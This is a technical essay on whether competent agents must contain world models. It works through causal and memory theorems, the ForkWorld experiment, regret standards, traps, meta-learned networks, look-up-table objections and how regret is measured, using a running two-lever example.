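The causal theorem of Richens and Everitt is about informed agents. It treats the agent as a *policy oracle*, a function that takes a description of an intervention and returns a policy. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this is not a good model of an agent. Real agents notice changes through senses that are part of the world, whereas a policy oracle has, in effect, an extra sense organ outside the world. In the betting example, the agent sees neither the lever nor the hatch, yet it changes its bet as soon as someone forces the hatch open.

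In the comments, one of the paper's authors agreed that this is unnatural and gave a reply that also appears in a footnote to the paper. Adapting to an unknown change is strictly harder than adapting to a known one. An agent that copes without being told would cope equally well if told, since it could ignore the message. The theorem therefore applies to that agent too, and to one that first infers what has changed and then acts on its inference.

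The reply is logically valid, but it extends the theorem only if such agents exist. They can't be optimal in the single decisions that the theorem covers. An uninformed agent has one policy for all interventions, and the assumption of domain dependence means that no single policy is best under all of them. It can't come close to optimal either, because a hatch forced open and a hatch forced to jam look the same to it but require opposite bets. Its worst-case loss is therefore at least one half. An agent that bets by tossing a coin achieves that loss, and its bets reveal nothing about the levers. Better sensors would help only until an intervention fixed or hid what they show.

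An uninformed agent can meet the premise if it can practice after each change, but then the conclusion weakens. Suppose the agent learns after every bet whether it was right, and always places the bet that would have been right more often so far. With enough practice, it bets almost optimally under any mixture of interventions. An observer who lets it practice under each mixture can find its switching points and recover *p* and *q*. But the agent began with only two counters and no information about the levers, so the probabilities came from the world during the practice rounds.

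Richens and Everitt exclude agents that learn on the job by requiring adaptation without retraining. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't try random decisions on the patients, so must already have the knowledge needed to adapt. For an agent that does learn on the job, a theorem has to be about what experience leaves in the agent's memory.

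### Two worlds that need different actions in the same place

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that must succeed at every goal in several worlds without being told which one it is in. The world doesn't change during an episode. The agent sees the current state and its goal, and condenses everything that has happened into a memory. Its memory and goal together determine the probabilities with which it chooses each action.

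An agent may not need to know which of two worlds it is in, because the same action may be good in both. Yamin and colleagues therefore assume a *bottleneck*, a state that every nearly optimal agent reaches with probability at least ρ in either world. For some goal, no action at the bottleneck is good in both worlds, and choosing an action that isn't good in the agent's world lowers the value by at least *g*.

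Their Theorem 1 limits how similar the agent's memories can be at this point. Suppose that in every world and for every goal, the agent's value is within ε of the best achievable by an agent that knows the world. If it reaches the bottleneck at time *t*, and each step multiplies the value of later rewards by γ, the probability that it chooses a wrong action there is at most

η = ε/(ργᵗ*g*).

This holds because at least a share ρ of episodes reach the bottleneck, and each wrong choice there costs at least γᵗ*g*. Let η₁ and η₂ be the limits for the two worlds. In one world, the agent's memory leads to an action that is good there with probability at least 1 − η₁. In the other, its memory leads to one of those same actions with probability at most η₂. Since equal memories lead to equal choices, the distributions of memories must differ by at least

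1 − η₁ − η₂

in *total variation distance*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

For example, suppose an agent watches someone pull lever A nine times and then gets one pull itself. The bottleneck is the Ready hatch before that pull, so ρ = 1 and *g* = 0.2, and we can ignore discounting. An agent that follows the majority chooses wrongly 9.9% of the time and loses about 0.02. The theorem then requires a distance of at least 0.80, which is exactly the distance for an agent that remembers only "mostly opened" or "mostly jammed". An agent that chooses by coin toss loses 0.1, and for that loss the theorem allows a distance of zero.

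The theorem doesn't require the agent to update beliefs by Bayes' rule or store a label for the world. But it compares the agent with one that knows the world from the start, so the agent must get its evidence before the bottleneck and lose very little performance in doing so. With 100 pulls and no demonstration, the first pull is already a bottleneck. The agent's memory can't yet depend on *p*, so the theorem's conclusion is false there, and therefore no learner can satisfy its premise.

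### From separate memories to a model

An agent's memory can differ between two worlds without containing a model of either. To derive a model, Yamin and colleagues add *probe goals*, whose best achievable value after an action equals the expected result of some test on the next state. "Have the hatch open at the next step" is a probe goal, because its value after pulling A is *p*.

They also assume that the memory is *value-sufficient*, meaning that after any history that can occur in any world, one can calculate from the memory alone how good every action is for every probe goal, with an error of at most ε₁. Let ε₂ be the largest error from using the available probe goals in place of the tests one cares about. By Theorem 2, if two histories leave the same memory, the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most 2(ε₁ + ε₂) on those tests. Some decoder can therefore turn the memory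 into next-state probabilities with an error no larger than this. If we also assume that small errors in the probabilities cause only small errors in planning, we could use the decoded model to plan for the agent's ordinary goals.

The theorem relies mostly on value-sufficiency, which doesn't follow from success at the ordinary goals. Value-sufficiency covers even actions that a competent agent never takes. It also fails for a learner before the first pull, when the agent's memory is the same in both lever worlds but the value of pulling A is 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other. Any single estimate is off by at least 0.2 in one of them, and the theorem then allows an error of 0.4, which is the entire difference between the two values.

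For each memory, the decoder in the proof picks one history that leads there and returns the true probabilities at the end of that history, so the observer who builds the decoder must already know them. A memory that holds only the present state and the label "A is better" would be enough, because the observer would supply the 0.7 and the 0.5.

### The ForkWorld experiment

Yamin and colleagues tested these ideas in *ForkWorld*, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The goal specifies which arm to follow to its end. In half the episodes, the actions "up" and "down" have swapped effects, and nothing in the corridor shows whether they are swapped. An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct end within 50 steps and loses 0.01 per step. The researchers trained six kinds of agent for 5,000 episodes each and repeated the training eight times.

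After training, they fitted a simple classifier to predict the world from each uninformed agent's internal activity at the fork, and trained a decoder to predict the next position from that activity and the chosen action. The last column compares the decoder's error rate with that of always predicting the most frequent next position.

| Agent | Success rate | World identified on later visits to the fork | Error with memory / without |
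|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Sees its last three positions and the actions between them | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 / 0.47 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 / 0.46 |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 / 0.48 |
| No memory, informed of the world | 1.00 | – | 0.00 / 0.50 |
| Recurrent network, informed of the world | 0.78 | – | 0.00 / 0.52 |

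On the first visit to the fork, the classifier was right 48% of the time for all four uninformed agents, which is no better than chance. After an agent with memory had entered an arm and come back, the classifier identified the world almost perfectly from the agent's internal activity.

The success rates partly reflect difficulties in training. The agent without memory could have succeeded half the time by always choosing "up" when the goal was the upper end and "down" when it was the lower one, but it did much worse. Yamin and colleagues explain that the two worlds gave it contradictory training signals at the fork, where it often dithered until time ran out. The recurrent networks also fell short of 1.00, but probably not because they lacked information, since telling such a network which world it was in didn't raise its success rate above 0.78.

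The experiment supports the general idea better than it supports Theorem 1. An agent that knows the world passes the fork once, so the theorem's bottleneck is the first visit, when an uninformed agent's memory can't contain anything about the world. Yamin and colleagues found the separation on later visits, which the optimal informed agent never makes. With the rewards and discounting they used, the theorem allows a loss of at most about 1% of the achievable value. An uninformed agent that picks its first move by coin toss, and corrects it one step later if necessary, loses about 2%. No uninformed agent can do better than that in both worlds, so none in ForkWorld can satisfy the premise.

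### Judging the agent by what it has seen

A learner can satisfy the premise of Nayebi's Theorem 5, which also concerns pairs of histories that look alike at the last step but call for opposite choices. The premise compares each bet with the best bet anyone could make from the same history, so it does not penalize a learner for ignorance before there is any evidence.

Suppose the two lever worlds are equally likely, and the agent sees nine pulls of A before betting on the tenth. The chance that the tenth pull opens the hatch is 0.69 if seven of the nine did, and 0.31 if only two did. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it is in the same position as the agent that forgot the sign about swapped levers, and its average regret over the two cases is at least 0.28. If it instead confuses five openings with four, the chances are 0.58 and 0.42, so the minimum average regret falls to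 0.14.

Yamin and colleagues require a small loss in every world and for every goal, while Nayebi requires low regret only on average over a stated distribution of pairs and bets, so the agent may confuse histories that rarely come up. The agent of Yamin and colleagues must also gather its own evidence and bear the consequences, whereas in Nayebi's theorem the evaluator chooses the histories and the agent only predicts what will follow. An agent that would never have tried lever A can still pass if it draws the right conclusion from seeing someone else try it.

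Nayebi applies the theorem to agents whose circumstances shift between several *regimes*, such as the two lever worlds. If the average regret is 1% and the chances are as far from even as 0.69 and 0.31, the agent can confuse the regimes in at most 3.6% of the tested cases where the difference matters. Nayebi compares the resulting internal state to an emotion or a bodily drive, which also adjusts behavior across many tasks. The theorem implies only that memory distinguishes the regimes, not that a separate, lasting variable does so.

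### What counts as learning well

The memory theorems don't specify how fast an agent must learn. The most common standard is *sublinear regret*, which requires the total loss to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the loss per step shrinks toward zero. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes this as a way to formalize the idea that an agent learns its environment.

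The learner that tries A nine times doesn't meet this standard. It settles on the wrong lever 9.9% of the time however long it runs, so its long-run regret is about 3% if *p* = 0.7 and 4% if *p* = 0.3. To do better, it has to try A more times when it has more pulls left. If it tries A 51 times in 10,000 pulls, its regret is below 0.3% in both worlds.

An agent with sublinear regret can still take far too long to learn to be useful. *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* describes an agent that must type a password of *n* + 1 binary digits to earn any reward. It can always start again, so no mistake is permanent, and the environment is simple to describe. But the agent can find the password only by trying possibilities, which takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps. For 20 digits, that is about half a million attempts on average. Under a premise that mentions only eventual learning, an agent would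 count as competent even if it couldn't learn within any realistic lifetime.

*Asymptotic optimality* places no limit on early losses. The weak version, which Leike and Hutter discuss, requires the gap between the agent's future reward and the best achievable to shrink to zero only on average over time, so the agent can keep testing the worse lever as long as the tests become ever rarer. The strong version requires the gap itself to shrink to zero, so the probability of pulling the worse lever must also shrink to zero. An agent could meet either version after wasting its first billion pulls, so the premise alone implies nothing about what the agent knows at any particular time.

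*Bayes-average performance* is the expected reward over a prior on worlds, including losses during learning. If the two lever worlds are equally likely, pulling A until jams lead by four is nearly optimal. The optimal rule has the same form, but the required lead shrinks as the pulls run out.

### Mistakes that no one can undo

All three standards become harder to use if the environment contains *traps*, meaning states from which the agent can never recover what it has lost. Suppose in one world the first pull of A welds the hatch shut, while in another the first pull of B does. The agent has no warning, so in at least one world it loses everything with probability at least one half. Kosoy uses an example with this structure to show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, even when the class contains only two environments.

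One way around this is to assume there are no traps, as the communicating condition does. Another is to divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or judge the agent in each episode from wherever the earlier ones left it. A trap then lowers the agent's score in only one episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to meet this standard across broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, which is unacceptable for a surgeon or a spaceship.

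Agents can achieve asymptotic optimality despite traps, but doing so is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Suppose such an agent stops trying some course of action after *n* attempts. There is a computable environment that has behaved identically so far but would give the maximum reward forever after the next attempt. The agent would be far from optimal there, so it must try everything infinitely often, as long as the opportunities keep coming.

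If one of those things destroys the agent with probability at least *ε* each time, the chance of surviving *k* attempts is at most (1 − *ε*)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as *k* grows. If each pull of a lever has a 1% chance of burning down the building, an agent has a 5% chance of surviving 300 pulls. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call an agent that can't destroy itself "incapacitated", because an agent in the real world that can't reach any dangerous action has lost most of its abilities. They prove a slightly weaker result for weak asymptotic optimality. The theorems assume that the true environment doesn't offer nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring.

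A premise that requires asymptotic optimality in all computable environments selects for reckless agents, which keep trying actions that could destroy them. People wouldn't normally call such agents competent.

Bayes-average performance remains a meaningful goal when there are traps, because an agent can weigh the risk of exploring against the expected benefit. But the agent may then choose to remain ignorant, even in an environment without traps, as an example from Cohen and colleagues shows. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% chance to this change never coming. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After an unsuccessful try at step 100, the agent puts the chance that the change will ever come at only 1 in 103, and another try would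 lower the expected value to less than 0.46. The agent gives up, and if the change comes at step 200, it gets half the reward it could from then on. An observer can't infer from the agent's good average performance that it knows what the second action does.

An agent can learn more safely if it can ask for help. In Kosoy's setting, the agent may hand any decision to an advisor who never enters a trap and who takes a best action with at least some small probability. Such an advisor may still choose poorly, since even random choices qualify where there are no traps. For a finite list of possible worlds, Kosoy constructs an agent with sublinear regret. If the agent plans 16 times as far ahead, the bound on its total regret grows only eightfold and the bound on its number of requests for help only doubles. Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, called Mentee, that explores only by letting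 a mentor act. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. An observer should conclude that either agent knows where the traps are only if it avoids them without help.

No standard handles traps well when the agent is on its own. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls it a big open question what agents should do in environments that may contain traps.

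### Networks trained to learn

Researchers also train some neural networks for roughly Bayes-average performance. In *memory-based meta-learning*, they train a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, on many short tasks drawn from a distribution. They then fix its weights, so it can adapt to a new task only through its internal state. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) argues that the resulting strategies are nearly optimal by construction, because the training minimizes an estimate of the average loss over all possible tasks.

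*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on ten prediction tasks and four tasks with two levers. All the tasks were 20 steps long and simple enough for the Bayes-optimal behavior to be calculated. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states with those of Bayes-optimal agents. They tried to translate each state of one agent into a state of the other, so that the two would stay matched as new observations arrived and produce the same outputs. Translating the network's states into Bayes-optimal ones worked well, but translating in the other direction didn't always work. They attribute this to the networks keeping distinctions that don't matter. After two heads and one tail, a Bayes-optimal agent is in the same state whatever the order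 of the tosses, while a network may be in a different state for each order.

In the lever tasks, the states of untrained networks often matched about as closely as those of trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network maps almost every history to a distinct internal state and so keeps a complete record by accident. Such a network could have the separate memories that the theorems of Yamin and Nayebi require without being able to use them, so finding these memories in an agent is not evidence that it is competent.

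Later work confirmed that good performance doesn't determine how an agent represents its situation. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compared conventional meta-trained networks with networks that have a separate module for predicting the next observation and reward. The six kinds of tasks included some with levers whose quality changes over time. Even when both kinds of network learned the best policy, the internal states of those with the predictive module were closer to Bayes-optimal beliefs.

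The two kinds of network performed differently when gaining information meant giving up immediate reward. In one task, one of ten levers gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1. An eleventh lever gives at most 1, but the exact amount reveals which lever gives 5. Pulling it first loses about 4.5 on average relative to pulling the best lever from the start, while trying the ten levers one by one loses 18. Kuo and colleagues found that only the networks with the predictive module learned the best policy. A premise that includes such tasks can therefore distinguish agents that score equally well on ordinary levers.

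## Excluding policies that succeed by look-up table

Suppose an agent in the lever world knows that *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5. For each goal, it compares the possible courses of action and chooses the one most likely to succeed. Someone records which lever it pulls for every goal and every history up to some length, and gives the list to a second agent, which looks up each pull. This second agent, a *look-up table*, does no planning, but within the recorded length it pulls the same levers as the planner, so it succeeds equally often.

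This is an obstacle for any theorem meant to show that competent agents contain planners. Regret bounds and thresholds, whether worst-case or average, depend only on the environment and the agent's behavior. If the planner satisfies such a premise, so does its table, which is then a counterexample to the theorem. A stricter standard doesn't help, because the table meets every standard the planner meets. The premise therefore has to restrict something besides behavior, such as the agent's size, or cover more situations than a table can list.

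### A stored reply for every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block used such a table to argue that behavior alone can't show whether a system is intelligent. He imagined a judge and a machine exchanging typed sentences for an hour. Anyone could type only finitely many strings of sentences in that time. A large team of programmers lists all the strings in which one party's sentences are sensible, perhaps by writing down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine does the same with the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

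Block's machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, so it passes even a worst-case test. But Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. The same method could also control a robot with coarse, camera-like eyes, because the robot can receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in an hour.

Block allows that Martians could be intelligent with mechanisms very different from ours, as long as those mechanisms aren't like a look-up table. A premise about agents can likewise exclude look-up tables without requiring a particular design.

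A planner may also well have produced the agent's table. One could therefore weaken the conclusion to say that there is a planner either in the agent or in the process that produced the agent. A table filled in by a planner would then no longer be a counterexample, but the theorem would establish less about the agent itself.

### A limit on length

One could build a version of Block's machine for a test of any fixed length, but longer tests need much larger machines. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* therefore excludes look-up tables by limiting the length of a policy's description.

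In the lever world, each pull from Ready has two possible results, so the number of possible histories doubles with each pull. A table for a single goal needs one row for each history that can precede a pull. For a run of 10 pulls, that is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 rows. For 20 pulls it is about a million, and for 100 pulls about 10³⁰. The table doesn't have to list the agent's own earlier pulls, because they follow from the results. By contrast, the rule "pull A until jams lead openings by four, then pull B" fits on one line however long the run is.

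*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) makes the same point about conversation. A finite table could hold every possible conversation in which two people exchange 10²⁰ bits, but it would be far too large for the observable universe. The paper also discusses a common reply to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a program that converses without understanding. The reply is that a table's lack of understanding is irrelevant because nobody could build the table. If a compact, efficient program gave the same answers, however, we would have to explain how it did so, and the explanation would presumably be that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. The paper treats this reply as interesting but takes no position on whether such a program would have a mind.

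*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates how small a table can be. It counts something as a table if it stores a representation of every input and its output, in any code that keeps the entries distinct. If the table has *M* entries in total and entry *i* appears *nᵢ* times, it takes up at least

Σ *nᵢ* log₂(*M*/*nᵢ*) bits.

For example, suppose a 10,000-bit program answers 502 questions correctly, with no two inputs or outputs the same. A table of those answers would have 1,004 different entries and need at least 10,011 bits, so the program isn't a table. It may still not compute the function we think it does, since another function could give the same 502 answers.

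The bound is less useful for agents with few actions. If half the rows for a 10-pull run have action A and half have B, the formula gives about 13,300 bits. But a list of only the actions, arranged by a fixed ordering of the histories, takes 1,023 bits. This list stores no inputs, so the bound doesn't cover it, though most people would still call it a table.

Some policies are hybrids. For example, a program could count how many more jams than openings there have been, then look up the difference in a short table. Readers raised similar cases in the comments on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, and the author replied that such a program does some of the computing because its first step captures something about the function. That seems right, but it means a length limit can't divide all policies neatly into tables and non-tables.

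### Environments the table doesn't cover

One can enlarge the environment class beyond what the table covers instead of limiting length. If the runs grow from 20 pulls to 21, the old table has no entry for about a million new histories, while the counting rule still works. Altair notes that a policy with agent structure may similarly be able to handle environments outside the class used to test it.

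The best reason to distinguish calculating a function from looking it up in a table is that the two behave differently on inputs the table leaves out, so knowing which one a system uses helps predict what it will do in untested situations. In the comments on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, the author gave this reason to a reader who had argued that, for most practical purposes, calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. The author agrees that the difference hardly matters if the table covers every possible input.

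Using a larger class of environments excludes look-up tables only if the environments they don't cover affect the agent's score enough. Suppose an infinite list of mazes has weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that has memorized routes through only the first seven fails in all the others, but their total weight is 1/128, so its average loss is below 1%. A worst-case premise would exclude this agent, but an average-case premise might not.

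### Limits that exclude the wrong policies

If the length limit is too low, it also excludes capable agents, because "there's only so much you can do in a ten-line python program," as Altair puts it.

Before that happens, the limit may exclude the planner and keep the table. Suppose the shortest planner for the levers takes 8,000 bits. The column of actions for a 12-pull run takes 4,095 bits, so a limit of 5,000 admits the table but not the planner. For 13 pulls the column takes 8,191 bits, so a limit of 8,000 admits only the planner. Altair's remedy is to keep the limit at or above the length of some policy that is an agent, but this requires knowing what counts as an agent and how short such a policy can be.

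A performance requirement that is too strict can also exclude every policy. If we measure regret against an agent that knows whether *p* is 0.7 or 0.3, no learner can keep its regret to 1% in both cases over 100 pulls, though some can over 10,000.

The result can depend on the order in which we take the limits. Learners can meet the performance requirement if we lengthen the run before tightening the requirement, but none can if we tighten it while keeping the run fixed at 100 pulls.

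The same is true of length. A fixed cap on length eventually excludes every table as the runs get longer, but if the cap doubles with each extra pull, the table always fits. Altair acknowledges that a limit in several variables may not exist for this reason, and that the hoped-for theorem may hold only for limits taken in a particular order.

In practice, developers build larger systems and give them longer tasks at the same time, but look-up tables grow so quickly that the length limit still excludes them on fairly short tasks. A neural network with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is too small to hold the column of actions for a run of 44 pulls. Doubling the network's size would make room for only one more pull.

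### Limiting time or training data

A limit on computation time favors look-up tables over planners. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that, with enough memory, a look-up table reduces computing to a minimum. If we arrange the lever table as a tree that branches at each result, finding the right pull after 20 results takes 20 steps, while a planner that calculates probabilities will usually need more.

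*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) draws a similar contrast for trained systems. Training searches for a good program, and that program may itself search for good actions. According to the paper, a penalty on length should favor programs that search, because a short search routine can replace a long list of answers. For example, a general maze solver can be shorter than the list of turns through one long maze, so selecting for short programs could produce a solver even if training used only that maze. A penalty on running time should instead favor programs that rely on work done in advance.

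The paper also offers a speculative conjecture that the smallest circuit for a problem never contains a search of this kind. A circuit has no loops, so it needs another copy of a step each time the step is repeated, whereas a program can describe the step once. Limiting a circuit's size is therefore partly like limiting a program's running time, so an author who limits description length must specify the language of the description.

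Time limits can still help when combined with length limits. A short program could try every possible plan, which would take far too long to be useful, and only a time limit would exclude it. A time limit might also exclude the program in the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* that plans without ever storing a best model, if it does need more computation than a program with a separate model.

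Limiting training data excludes memorization more directly. Suppose an agent learns from 10,000 runs of 20 pulls. Even if the runs differ as much as possible, they include only 76,383 of the roughly one million histories in the table, or about 7%. If the agent also does well after the other histories, it must be using some pattern that those histories share with the ones it has seen.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* has a simple model of this effect. If training can supply *P* units of improvement and the environment has *N* instances that each need a different policy, each instance gets *P*/*N* units. Training could instead spend *f*(*x*) units on finding a program that contributes *x* units of its own search to every instance. The total for each instance is then

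(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

With *P* = 10,000, *x* = 10 and *f*(*x*) = 5,000, the search program is better for more than 500 instances. The paper calls this a toy model, and the assumption that no two instances share anything is unrealistic. In most environments, heuristics that work across many instances compete with both tables and search.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes that a large language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, the rarity of a task, relative to its difficulty, should matter more for language models than for people. For example, a model that only matches stored cases should lose more of its skill than a person would when switching from chess to chmess, a version of chess with altered rules. The hypothesis is useful for designing tests, but it depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently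 similar". If any game with pieces and legal moves is similar enough, the theory is compatible with a model that searches.

A limit on training data, unlike a limit on program length, also fails to exclude a look-up table written by hand. Block's programmers could fill in the table by reasoning about each entry, and the machine would need no training data. When a system's training is unknown, its program size is also easier to check than the amount of data it was trained on.

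### Short programs that are not agents

Excluding look-up tables still leaves some policies that aren't agents. The wall-follower is shorter than any maze solver that plans, and the rule that counts jams and openings is nearly optimal without planning. A length limit excludes long lists, but only a more varied environment class can exclude such short heuristics.

Even when a length limit forces an agent to store a model, the agent may not plan with it. In the bets on how often a transition occurs in 20 tries, the table of right answers for lever A has 14 rows of "more than *k*" followed by seven of "at most *k*". The table for all 18 transitions has 378 answers, at one bit each. An agent can replace each group of 21 answers with the number at which they switch. Each number fits into five bits, so all 18 take 90. For openings with lever A, the number is 14, and dividing it by 20 gives *p*.

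So the compressed table is very close to a world model. But to use it, the agent only compares *k* with a stored number and then carries out a fixed routine. It never considers what might happen after each pull, and it couldn't handle a goal of another kind. In this example, the length limit turns recoverable information into a stored model but doesn't produce a planner.

Simplicity also doesn't determine what an agent wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a policy as what a planner produces from a reward function. An agent that always pulls A might be maximizing a reward for pulling A, minimizing the opposite reward, or following a fixed habit while every reward is zero. The paper shows that such artificial explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, and that counting running time as well as length doesn't remove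 the problem. Concluding that an agent contains a planner with a particular goal therefore requires evidence beyond a short description of its behavior.

### Whether recovery theorems are about structure

Since the table gives the same answers as the planner, an observer can recover the same *p* from it. Readers of the recovery theorems disagree about whether this means a competent agent has a world model.

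According to *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, the causal theorem does not show that an agent has a world model, because that is a claim about structure and the theorem concerns only behavior. The post compares it with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which lets an observer construct a utility function from sufficiently consistent choices but doesn't show that the agent stores or maximizes one.

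The post also gives the example of questioning a person or a language model about health. One set of questions might use variables such as sodium intake and blood pressure, and another might use diet and life expectancy. The answers would give a causal model in each set of terms, though the person may not think in either. The post still treats the theorem as a real advance, because it shows what an agent's behavior implies about causes in whatever terms the observer chooses.

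Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses the world model in its policy to plan, and they say their theorem on goals doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows. But they also write that any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model in its *activations*, the values its network computes while processing an input, because the activations determine the policy.

The table shows how weak this claim can be. To answer one bet, the agent looks up one row, which contains only the side to choose. Nothing active at that moment contains *p*. An observer has to combine the agent's answers to many bets to recover *p*, so someone who examines the agent during a single decision might find no world model, even though the theorem is true.

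If we read a recovery theorem as a claim about behavior, we can use it to extract a model from an agent and predict the environment with that model. The theorem also implies that nobody can build or train such an agent without supplying the information in the model, either in advance or through experience. Richens and colleagues therefore argue that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world.

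A structural reading would also let us predict what happens if we change the agent. If we change the planner's stored value of *p* from 0.7 to 0.3, its switching point moves from 14 to 6, and eight of its 21 bets on openings change together. To make the same change in the table, we would have to edit eight separate rows. The planner can also use its new value for goals it has never faced, while the table has no rows for them.

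Researchers who study the insides of neural networks look for such coordinated changes when they edit a network's representation of the world. Richens and colleagues warn that making these changes a condition for having a world model risks circular reasoning, since an agent that responds correctly to every such edit already comes close to satisfying the premise of the causal theorem. This circularity is a problem for a theorem that assumes the coordinated changes, but not for an experiment that finds them.

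## Measuring whether a trained agent meets the premise

In the examples so far, we knew *p* and *q* and could calculate every regret. To test a trained agent, we have to measure how often it succeeds, find the highest success rate any agent could achieve, and choose which of a huge number of goals to try.

1. Before running the agent, write down the environments, the goals, the regret limit and the rule for combining scores.
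2. For each goal, calculate the best achievable success probability, or at least find limits on it.
3. Run the agent on each goal often enough to estimate its success rate.
4. Calculate the regret for each goal.
5. Report the average regret, the regret on the worst few percent of goals, and the worst regret found.
6. Search for goals with even higher regret, using a program that looks for the agent's weaknesses.

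Fixing the plan first stops testers from dropping the goals that an agent failed, or from choosing a limit that it happens to meet.

The third step can take many runs. Suppose the levers open the hatch with probabilities *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, and the agent chooses between them by tossing a coin. It succeeds 60% of the time, so its regret on "Open next" is 14%. To meet a limit of 10%, it would have to succeed at least 63% of the time. It has about a 30% chance of doing so by luck in 100 runs, and about a 3% chance in 1,000.

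### Finding the best achievable score

In a small world, a planning algorithm can calculate the best score exactly. Take the goal "at least 13 openings in 20 pulls", and let *W*(*r*, *s*) be the best chance of getting *s* more openings in *r* more pulls. If a lever opens the hatch with probability *x*, pulling it gives a chance of

*x* *W*(*r* − 1, *s* − 1) + (1 − *x*) *W*(*r* − 1, *s*),

and *W*(*r*, *s*) is the larger of the values for the two levers. Working up from *r* = 0 gives *W*(20, 13) = 0.77. In Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a graph algorithm similarly computes the highest possible return for each of many small mazes.

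In a large world nobody can do this calculation, so testers compare the agent with the strongest known agent or the best human. If that reference isn't optimal, the measured regret is too small. The table shows the coin-tossing agent's measured regret against several references.

| Reference | Its success rate | Measured regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always pulls A (optimal) | 0.70 | 14% |
| Pulls A three times in four | 0.65 | 8% |
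| Also tosses a coin | 0.60 | 0% |

With the second reference, the agent would pass a limit of 10% that it really fails. In general, if the agent's true regret is δ and the reference's own regret is κ, the measured regret is

(δ − κ)/(1 − κ).

The gap can be larger for longer goals. For "at least 13 openings in 20 pulls", the true regret is 46%, but the regret measured against the second reference is only 31%. If the agent does better than the reference, the measured regret is negative, which makes the problem obvious.

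A tester can also compare the agent with a score that no agent could exceed. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the coin-tossing agent's regret is at most 40%. The best score on an easier version of the task, such as a maze with some walls removed, often gives a tighter limit. Reporting both figures, here 8% and 40%, shows the range in which the regret could lie.

Because the optimum is unknown, *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) measures how far a score falls below a fixed upper reference, as a fraction of the distance between that reference and a lower one. With references of 0.65 and 0.5, the coin-tossing agent would get 0.33. These numbers are useful for comparing agents, but we can't substitute them for δ in a theorem.

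### Regret estimates in environment design

Researchers training an agent often need to estimate its regret in thousands of environments while it is still changing. In *unsupervised environment design*, a program chooses the *levels*, or versions of an environment, on which an agent trains. A program rewarded only when the agent fails will build mazes with unreachable exits. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) therefore rewards the program for the agent's regret, which is zero if no agent could succeed.

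PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, trains a second agent, the *antagonist*, to stand in for the best possible agent, which is unknown. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score over several attempts minus the first agent's average score. Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the antagonist and the level-building program cooperate perfectly, the first agent minimizes its worst-case regret. But Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, point out that such training often fails to converge. The first agent then only has to become as good as the antagonist. Gur and colleagues instead set the standard on each level by whichever of the two agents does better there. This helps when the antagonist stops improving, but if neither agent has learned to unlock doors, a maze with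 its exit behind a locked door still has an estimated regret of zero.

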